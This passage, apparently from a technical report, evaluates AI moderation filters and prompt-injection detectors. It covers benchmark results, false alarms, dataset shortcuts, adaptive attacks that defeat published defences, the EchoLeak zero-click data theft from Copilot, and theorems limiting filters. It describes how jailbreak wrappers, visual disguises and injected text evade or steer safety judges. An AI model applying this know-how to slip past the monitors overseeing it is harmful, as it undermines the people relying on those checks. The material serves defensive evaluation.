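| Input | Instruction, question, and text or images | Written policies and text | Written policies and text |
| Output | Score from 0 to 1 | Reasoning and a label | Reasoning and a label |
| Average F1, text safety tests | 84.9% | 84.9% | Not reported |
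| F1, adaptability test | 91.3% | 94.1% | Not reported |
| Every policy judged correctly | Not reported | 43.6% | 46.3% |

The parameter counts for gpt-oss-safeguard come from Microsoft's catalogue page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Mistral ran the two F1 tests, on its own model and OpenAI's smaller one, and OpenAI ran the last test, so each company was evaluating a product of its own.

### How Shieldstral applies a question

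Shieldstral's input has three parts. The instruction sets the context and strictness, the question states the policy, and the document is the text or image to check. The model computes a logit for "yes" and another for "no", and softmax turns them into a score, as in the fine-tuned text classifiers. The standard threshold is 0.5. Because the model doesn't write out reasoning, it needs only one pass through the input. It runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

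Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples. Most came from public collections of safety data, which they converted into the same three-part format. They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. They paired each rewritten text with a question about each rule, and the correct answer was "yes" for the broken rule and "no" for the other. This discourages the model from answering "yes" whenever a text looks unsafe.

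The adaptability test used a similar design with a different set of 52 narrow categories. On a separate validation set, adding the generated examples raised the F1 score from 61.1% to 84.4%, and merging several versions of the model raised it to 88.7%. The adaptability test covers harms such as violence, drug crimes and privacy violations, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection. A bank can't tell from the 91.3% how well Shieldstral would separate questions about savings accounts from questions about shares.

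Shieldstral did much worse in an independent test on social media posts. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Bluesky and labelled them according to the social network's rules. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, while Shieldstral flagged 34%. It caught 96% of the unsafe posts, but only 7% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. The general Mistral model used for comparison caught 88%, and 22% of the posts it flagged were unsafe.

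Shieldstral was trained mainly on short questions that each covered one concern, so Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words may have been a poor fit. A higher threshold might also have reduced the false alarms. But an owner who pastes in a full policy and keeps the standard threshold could get similar results.

### What gpt-oss-safeguard's scores mean

The last row of the comparison table comes from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. Even gpt-oss-safeguard-120b made at least one mistake on more than half the texts. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

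On the public test collection from OpenAI's 2022 moderation research, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9%. On ToxicChat they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below GPT-5's 81.0%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat a model that reasons from a written policy.

The model's written reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous sentence in a policy. However, it is not a reliable record of how the model applied the policy, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented policy language.

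### Judges read the attack too

The application gives the judge the rule and the suspect text in one sequence of tokens, just as the recruiting application combined its instructions with the CV. An attacker can therefore write text to influence the verdict, and this may be easier when the judge is a general language model trained to follow instructions. The judge may also share weaknesses with the model it protects, especially if both come from the same family.

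*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that, in published experiments, researchers have steered LLM judges' scores through the text being judged. It also reports that a judge's resistance to this varies with its instructions and the model used.

OpenAI's tests raise some concern about gpt-oss-safeguard. Given user messages meant to make it break a rule in the system message, the smaller version followed the rule 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model OpenAI built it from. The larger version followed the rule 73% of the time, compared with 78% for its base model. These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so they do not measure how often hostile text would change a classification.

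A developer can limit the damage from an attack on the judge by giving the judge no tools and accepting only a verdict in a fixed format. A successful attack then lets a bad text through but cannot make the judge send an email or reveal a file. Shieldstral has the same advantage because it outputs a single score.

### The price of a rule that can change overnight

A model that applies a written policy is most useful when the rule is new or likely to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when developers lack enough examples to train a classifier, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when good labels matter more than speed. A bank that begins selling a new kind of account can revise a written rule the same day, but a trained classifier might need new examples.

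Models that apply a written policy can be expensive to run. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning in recent launches. Majumdar and colleagues paid $49 for Gemini 3.5 and $63 for GPT-5.6 to check their 4,000 posts against the complete policy. At those rates, a million posts would cost about $12,000 to $16,000. The open model Gemma 4 processed 49 posts a minute with the complete policy and 61 with short definitions alone.

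Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the policy was worth the extra time because it roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved their F1 scores by up to 25%. Supplying past decisions as examples worked about as well for the best model, but it made Gemma 4 more than six times slower.

Even a detailed policy leaves room for interpretation, and small changes to a judge's wording can alter its error rates. When Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers chose the better decision in each case, and their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some disagreements therefore come from the policy itself, so a more capable judge would not remove them.

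OpenAI reduces the cost and delay of its internal Safety Reasoner by using smaller classifiers to choose which texts it checks. In some cases, the check runs while the user continues, and OpenAI intervenes later if the check finds a problem. That may be acceptable for a conversation about investments, where the bank can withdraw or correct an answer. If an assistant can make payments, the check has to finish before any money is sent.

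## What tests on fresh attacks and harmless prompts show

Companies that sell or publish filters usually test their own products, often on public collections that may also have supplied the training data. Two studies from 2026 avoid this overlap in different ways. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia wrote and generated thousands of new prompts and ran other developers' filters on them. Fomin used existing collections, but trained each classifier on all but one and tested it on the one left out.

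### 33 systems, four measures

Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom sells filters, published their benchmark in June 2026 and have since revised it. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are specialised filters, such as Llama Guard 4 and Lakera's hosted filter, Lakera Guard. The others are general language models, which received a one-line instruction to answer 1 if a text was harmful and 0 if not.

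The researchers measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, delay per prompt and cost. They did not combine these into one score, because a filter that suits an overnight review of old conversations may be too slow for a live chat.

| Test | Material | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation of prompts | Direct requests in 11 harm categories, and everyday requests | 1,100 | 300 |
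| Moderation of answers | Answers to most of the same prompts | 1,000 | 300 |
| Jailbreaks, in-house | Requests from the first test, disguised with 13 techniques | 5,507 | 899 |
| Jailbreaks, BET | 11 requests, which an automated tool altered in hundreds of ways | 8,233 | 836 |
| Jailbreaks, public | Two existing collections | 3,364 | 210 |
| Prompt injection, public | Two existing collections | 462 | 1,766 |

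In most harm categories, the researchers wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from public collections and generated 30 with an uncensored version of a Mistral model. In the first trial, Ministral 3B, a small general model also from Mistral, scored about 97% and beat every other system by a wide margin. The researchers suspected it was recognising the style of a related model, so they had a model from another family rewrite the 380 generated prompts. Ministral's score fell to 94%, and the other systems' scores changed little.

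The handwritten prompts give some idea of how well filters work on unfamiliar text. All 24 systems in this test caught a smaller share of the handwritten prompts than of the public ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 52% of the handwritten prompts and 81% of the public ones, and Qwen3Guard caught 91% and 98%. Some developers may have trained their filters on the public prompts, but the handwritten ones may also be harder, and the two groups do not cover exactly the same subjects.

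### The leaders

For each task, the table lists the system with the highest detection rate and any of the next four whose rates did not differ significantly from the leader's.

| Task | System | Detection | False positives | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation of prompts | Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
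| | Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Moderation of answers | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
| | Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| | PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |
| Jailbreak detection | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
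| Prompt-injection detection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.02 |

In content moderation, the best systems caught 93 to 96% of harmful texts, and the specialised filters did as well as the general models. The specialised filters' main advantage is speed, although the comparison favours those that ran locally on the researchers' own hardware, whose times exclude network delay. Their costs depend heavily on how the operator runs them. Processing many prompts together on a different graphics card cut the cost of the local filters by a median factor of 26.

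The false-positive rate of 0.0% comes from only 300 harmless prompts, and Waibl and colleagues calculate that a true rate of up to 1.3% could still produce no false alarms in a sample that small. In the application with a million prompts and 1,000 attacks, Qwen3Guard would catch 949 attacks, but at a false-positive rate of 1.3% it would also raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of the prompts it flagged would be actual attacks. The researchers also left out borderline requests, which they expect would cause more false alarms.

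The widely used moderation services ranked much lower. OpenAI's service caught 74.1% of harmful prompts and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. In a single run, Azure's harm filter caught 52.9% and flagged 1.7%. Much of the gap comes from which categories of harm the services cover. OpenAI's service caught 95% of requests about physically harming people but only 46% of those that violated someone's privacy, which is not one of its 13 categories. Azure's filter, which has no category for cyberattacks, caught 7% of requests for help with them. A company that needs protection only against hate and violence could ignore most of these misses.

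### A harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper

In the jailbreak tests, Lakera Guard caught almost every attack but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Most of these harmless prompts were ordinary requests inside a jailbreak wrapper, which is the wording, formatting or fictional scenario that an attacker puts around a harmful request. Waibl and colleagues label such prompts harmless because they want to know whether a filter recognises harmful intent rather than an unusual form.

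The difference is clearest in one part of the in-house test, which wrapped 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical stories and similar devices.

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 99% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 91% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69% | 62% |
| LLM Guard | 52% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 19% |
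| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 7% |

The four specialised detectors flagged harmless requests about as often as harmful ones, so they were responding mainly to the wrapper around the request. The two general models classified prompts mostly by the request itself.

Whether the detectors were wrong depends on what the deployer wants to stop. A writing website would not want to block a user who asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain. GuardrailAgent made this kind of mistake when it blocked a request to play a travel guide in Rome. But a bank might reasonably treat any message that tells its assistant to drop its rules as an attack, even if the message then asks for a cake recipe. The sender may be testing the wording on a safe question before using it on a dangerous one, and the bank's customers have no need for it. Meta similarly intends Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override instructions,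 whether or not they are harmful.

If a deployer labelled all these prompts attacks, Lakera Guard's 81.9% would become a detection rate. Its default setting would still be unsuitable for most applications, because it also flagged 20.3% of the 300 everyday prompts in the moderation test, which had no wrapper. Some of the disguises are also poor evidence of an attack. One technique translates requests into under-represented languages such as Zulu, but writing in Zulu is not suspicious. LLM Guard flagged 36% of the translated harmless requests, and Lakera Guard flagged 20%.

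The general models struck a better balance between catching jailbreaks and avoiding false alarms, judged by Waibl and colleagues' labels. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-5 mini caught 81.5% and flagged 7.6%. GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts.

Newer or larger models from the same company mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch many more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts and caught 86.4% of the jailbreaks, both lower rates than GPT-5.2's. One kind of visual disguise got past nearly every system, with a median detection rate of 11.6%. The two detectors that caught most of these prompts also flagged most of the harmless requests in the same disguise.

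The average false-positive rates on jailbreaks are less precise than they look. They give equal weight to three collections, and in one, BET, all 836 harmless prompts are versions of the same sentence. The larger Prompt Guard 2 averaged about 31%, but would average about 21% without BET. The researchers also ran the jailbreak tests only once.

### Injection tests that asked about harm

The specialised detectors clearly outperformed the general models on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%. Lakera Guard caught slightly more than PIGuard, but the difference was not significant and Lakera raised far more false alarms.

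Most of PIGuard's lead comes from one of the two test collections.

| System | Attacks caught, deepset collection | Attacks caught, Malignant collection |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 23% | 94% |

Many attacks in the deepset collection do not ask for anything very harmful. The general models were instructed to look for harmful requests, so a correct answer of "not harmful" to such an injection was counted as a miss. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that instructing the models to look for injection might narrow the gap with PIGuard. Their test therefore does not show that PIGuard recognises injections better than a general model instructed to look for them.

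These prompts were not new either. Both collections are public, and the deepset collection has been available since 2023, so PIGuard may have been trained on some of the attacks. The benchmark also does not test the main danger for an agent, because it includes no agents or tool calls. It leaves out attacks that develop over several messages, attacks that software optimises against a particular model, and real traffic. The newest general model it tests, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and current models may do better.

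### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin measured how much a classifier gains from training on the same kind of data it is tested on, which even a new test cannot show. The study, which appeared in February 2026 and has since been revised, combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples in total, 47% of them attacks. The samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless emails and instructions.

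Fomin trained linear probes, which classify a text from a language model's internal activations, and tested them in two ways. The first was ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the samples, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The test samples are new to the probe, but it has trained on others from the same datasets. The second was leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on every dataset except one and tests on the one left out. Fomin merged two very similar password datasets for this second test, which left 17 rounds.

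| Language model the probe read | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the AUC fell by 8.4 percentage points. Fomin reports falls of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The two Qwen probes did as well as the others in cross-validation but much worse than them on unfamiliar datasets.

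The AUC for left-out data combines scores from 17 probes. Some probes may give generally higher scores than others, so part of the fall in AUC could come from mixing their scales rather than from poor ranking within each dataset. But the ranking within some datasets was also poor. The AUC was 0.655 on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, compared with 0.994 on a collection called SafeGuard.

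When the training data included emails from the energy company Enron, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless Enron emails in the test. Without Enron emails in the training data, it wrongly flagged 17.4%. The two tests used different samples of Enron emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise. An operator who relied on the 0.8% figure for an assistant that reads business email could find that the filter blocked about one harmless email in six.

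Choosing a threshold was also difficult. The threshold with the best F1 score was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for another collection, so an operator facing a new kind of text would not know in advance what threshold to use.

The results also depended on the language model behind the probe. InjecAgent, another benchmark, hides attacks in tool outputs. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the benchmark's attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A developer using cross-validation to choose between these two models would not have seen this difference.

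### Shortcuts in the training data

A dataset shortcut is a pattern that helps a classifier only because of how the training data was assembled. For example, the Enron dataset contains only harmless texts, so a classifier can lower its training error by learning that an Enron-style email header means "harmless". The rule works on other Enron emails but fails when an attacker writes an email with a similar header, or when a harmless message arrives in an unfamiliar format.

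To look for such patterns, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each should ideally correspond to one concept. Fomin trained a logistic regression on the features, then repeated the training with each dataset left out. A feature's retention is

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets *i*, of (weight without dataset *i*) / (weight with every dataset).

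Suppose a feature has a weight of 10 when the classifier trains on all the datasets. If the weight falls to 3 when one dataset is left out and stays above 8 when any other is left out, the feature's retention is 0.3. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. Eight of Llama's 14 did little to distinguish attacks from harmless text and mostly identified particular datasets. The other six were harder to spot because they appeared more often in attacks. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. However, the share of top features counted as shortcuts depends on the cutoff, ranging for Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

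Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. Other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts explain the fall in performance.

### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
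|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second one cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give samples from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts | about 0 |
| Remove the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

This is hard because some of the information that identified a dataset also helped the probe recognise attacks. For the second remedy, Fomin found the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets and removed them from the activations. This raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail, the email-assistant contest, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

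This is plausible, because the source of a text can be evidence of whether it is an attack. A routine business email is usually harmless, while a message from a password-guessing contest is usually an attack. A classifier that could not tell these two kinds of text apart would lose that useful evidence as well as the incidental fact that one came from Enron and the other from a contest. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings for these remedies, so better versions might still help.

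A developer can at least measure the gap. Each of the 17 training rounds takes minutes with a simple probe, but could take a lot of compute with a large text classifier. The measurement will still depend on whether the chosen datasets resemble the application's traffic.

### Ready-made detectors on the same data

Fomin also ran four existing detectors on the collection. The last two rows show the Llama probe, tested only on datasets left out of its training, with thresholds set so that its false-positive rates match those of Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard.

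| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Extraction attempts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 37% | 49% | 37% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97% | 29% | 27% | 15% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 74% | 8% | 100% | 4.2% |
| deepset's detector | 99.8% | 97% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 46% | 20% | 21% | 12% | 0.4% |
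| Probe, looser threshold | 64% | 56% | 60% | 54% | 3.0% |

Each detector does best on the task it was designed for. Llama Guard 3, which is designed to detect harmful content, caught almost every plain harmful request but few indirect injections. ProtectAI v2, which is designed to detect injection, caught no plain harmful requests. The deepset detector flagged nearly everything, including four out of five harmless texts.

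At a 0.4% false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of indirect injection attacks and the probe caught only 21%. Fomin concludes that the probe does better on these attacks at equal false-positive rates, which is true against Llama Guard but not against Prompt Guard 2 at this rate. The comparison may be unfair to the probe, since nobody outside Meta knows whether Prompt Guard 2 was trained on some of the same collections. Still, these results give an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms no reason to prefer the probe.

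The perfect scores on extraction may also be misleading. Fomin put the same developer's instruction, which tells the model to guard a secret password, before every message in this category, and the text classifiers read the two together. If the instruction alone triggers a detector, every message will count as a caught attack, and the category contains no harmless messages that would reveal the error.

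### The wording of a judge's instructions

Fomin also measured how much a judge's results depend on the wording of its instructions, by giving Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions for classifying 10,054 indirect injections and harmless texts.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11% | 1.4% |
| Mention indirect injection by name | 24% | 0.5% |
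| Include three worked examples | 46% | 3.5% |
| Act as a security analyst | 93% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack more than doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught most attacks but also flagged ordinary text, including 91% of the harmless BIPIA emails. A fifth version asked the model to reason step by step, and the model never gave a readable verdict on the attacks.

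Larger models are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. When Waibl and colleagues replaced their one-line instruction with a longer description of a moderator's job, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. They used the short version for every general model in the main comparison, so the low scores of some Claude models partly reflect that choice. If an operator changes the judge's model, the old instructions may not work equally well.

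### Why the same filter gets different scores

Fomin reports that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of harmless texts, while Waibl and colleagues report about 31% in their jailbreak tests. These results are compatible because the two studies defined harmless texts and attacks differently. Liu tested 15 detectors in another setting, on the tool results that agents receive.

| Study and test | Attacks caught by Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Harmless texts flagged | Kind of harmless text |
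|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, jailbreaks | 49% | 0.4% | Ordinary emails and instructions |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | about 52% | about 31% | Mostly harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | about 58% | about 0.3% | Harmless prompts from injection collections |
| Liu, injections in AgentDojo | 69% | 1%, by choice of threshold | Results from simulated tools |
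| Liu, injections in BIPIA | 10% | 1%, by choice of threshold | Emails, tables and code |

Prompt Guard 2 detects jailbreaks at nearly the same rate in both studies and rarely flags ordinary text in either. Its false-positive rate is high only on prompts with a jailbreak wrapper, and many of those flags may be correct under Meta's definition. The variation in injection detection is real, however. Attacks in AgentDojo often contain the explicit override wording that Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect, which most attacks in BIPIA lack.

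The Protect AI results differ for similar reasons. The company's LLM Guard toolkit caught about 63% of the attacks in Waibl and colleagues' injection test, which uses public collections of injection prompts. Its ProtectAI v2 detector caught only 8% of Fomin's indirect injections, which hide instructions in other material. Akinrele and Gowda found that at a 5% false-positive limit, LLM Guard caught only 0.3% of injections when the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

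The two Llama Guard results come from different versions of the model and different prompts. Fomin's 97% comes from testing Llama Guard 3 on 920 requests from two well-known collections. Waibl and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on a wider range of harms and found a detection rate of 70%. The model caught 87% of requests about physical harm but only 47% of those about cheating, plagiarism and spam.

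Prompt Guard 2 can detect some attacks on agents when it is given each tool result as text. Liu tested it this way by placing attacks from InjecAgent inside tool results from τ-bench, another set of simulated tasks, and it caught 58% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Fomin says that Prompt Guard 2 cannot handle attacks on agents at all because its input has no place for descriptions of tools. It does lack that context, but an operator can still use it to check a supplier's email.

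Llama-3.1-8B caught 11% of indirect injections with Fomin's basic question. Liu also showed the model the user's request and asked whether the tool result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something else. With this prompt, it caught 55% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 78% in τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. It caught only 8% in BIPIA, which makes up more than half of Fomin's indirect injections. Liu's better question may have helped, but much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the attacks they used.

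PIGuard's scores vary the most. In Liu's tests, also at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. None of the BIPIA attacks in the test appeared there word for word, but they came from the same source as those texts and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard, which developers can download, has the weakness that leave-one-dataset-out testing exposes.

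PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool results. When Liu put the attacks inside τ-bench's tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of these and 56% of the nine that were not in its training data, so training on the words of an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

PIGuard's false alarms followed the same pattern. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of Waibl and colleagues' harmless prompts in the injection test, but 29.5% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, enough to stop 60% of the tasks. One of the flagged results, a message confirming a password change, received a score of 1.00. In a related test, Liu removed the field names from the tool results and kept only the values. This cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, so the format caused much of the problem.

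Adjusting a detector's threshold may not stop it from blocking harmless prompts. *PIDS-Bench* tested fine-tuned detectors with F1 scores above 0.96 on familiar data. No threshold kept false positives on harmless prompts about security and similar subjects to 10% while preserving an F1 of 0.95. The detectors gave about a third of the wrongly blocked prompts scores above 0.9.

Training on documents and tool results with instructions planted in them seems to help more. A Horizon-Labs detector trained this way caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. Liu searched the five most relevant sources of its training data and found no attacks from either test. At its default threshold, the detector flagged none of the harmless results in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. Even this detector caught only 38% of the attacks in BIPIA.

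Liu compared how the 15 detectors ranked on different benchmarks using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For false positives, τ was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. An operator choosing a filter for an agent can therefore learn something about false alarms from a published test on similar tool results, and can check the false alarm rate by running the agent's normal tasks without attacks. Detection rates are much harder to generalize from one test to another.

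## Adaptive attackers and protection that does not depend on detection

A published detection rate measures how well a filter catches attacks collected before the test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, so the attacks a deployed filter faces are not a random sample from any collection. Even if a filter catches 95% of a test set, an attacker needs only one attack that it misses, and can reuse that attack until somebody notices.

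Repetition alone helps the attacker. If each attempt independently has a chance *q* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

For a filter that misses 5% of attacks, this comes to 51% after 14 attempts and 92% after 50.

Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one attack often stops similar ones. VentureBeat reports that, in figures Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured chance was 78.6%. Anthropic's safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

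An attacker can also learn from each result. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that sees only whether an attempt succeeded and does not know which defence it faces. On an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt. PIGuard's perfect score on fixed attacks may have depended on a threshold that flags many harmless texts, since Liu found that it caught few attacks of this kind at a 1% false-positive rate. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on this agent, but of these only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the adapted attacks.

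In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### EchoLeak

One such failure affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can draw on a company's email and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw that let an attacker steal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack evaded the classifier Microsoft used to detect injections in outside content, then got past other protections.

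SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install.

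The classifier's detection rate cannot be inferred from this incident and may have been high. One miss was serious because the same assistant read strangers' email, had access to private files and could send information out.

### Limits on any filter

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, no filter that enforces rules about meaning can catch every violation. Its first result is that no filter can correctly classify every program under a rule about what programs do, such as a ban on malware. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes unlimited memory. Recognising malware is still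 hard in practice.

Their second result covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can accurately encode its answer in any way the user specifies, that the user may know how to decode it, and that the filter has no access to the code. It also counts an encoded version of a forbidden text as forbidden. Any innocent-looking answer could then be an encoded forbidden one, so a consistent filter would have to allow every answer or none. The proof covers only filters that take the answer alone as input, so it does not apply to Anthropic's newer classifiers, which also use the request.

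In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on filters that run much faster than the model and cannot see inside it. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a known minimum amount of computation.

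The proof constructs a special model, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof does not show that any model now in use has this weakness. The theorem also does not cover probes, because they read the model's internal activations. Another of their results covers filters on answers, including filters slower than the model itself, but it concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as the hidden consequences of a complicated business plan.

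*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. If similar prompts always get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass unchanged, the filter cannot make every output safe. This result does not apply to a filter that blocks everything above a threshold, because two nearly identical prompts can fall on opposite sides of the threshold and be treated differently.

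These theorems show that some attacks must get through under the stated conditions, but not how often real attackers would find them or how much effort that would take. A filter that catches 90% of real attacks would be consistent with all the theorems. Glukhov and colleagues themselves say that detection can make attacks harder, and recommend adding controls on what each user and source of text may do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) recommends that policy writers assume enforcement will make errors when no filter can enforce their policy exactly.

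### Two filters that each miss 10%

A developer might hope to make up for one filter's errors by adding another. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same text. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

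joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the fraction of attacks that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. That is 1% at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. Correlation reduces the benefit of the second filter, but eliminates it only if the second filter misses everything the first one misses.

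Many pairs of injection detectors are probably not independent. They often learn from the same public datasets, and several start from the same DeBERTa model, so they are likely to miss some of the same attacks.

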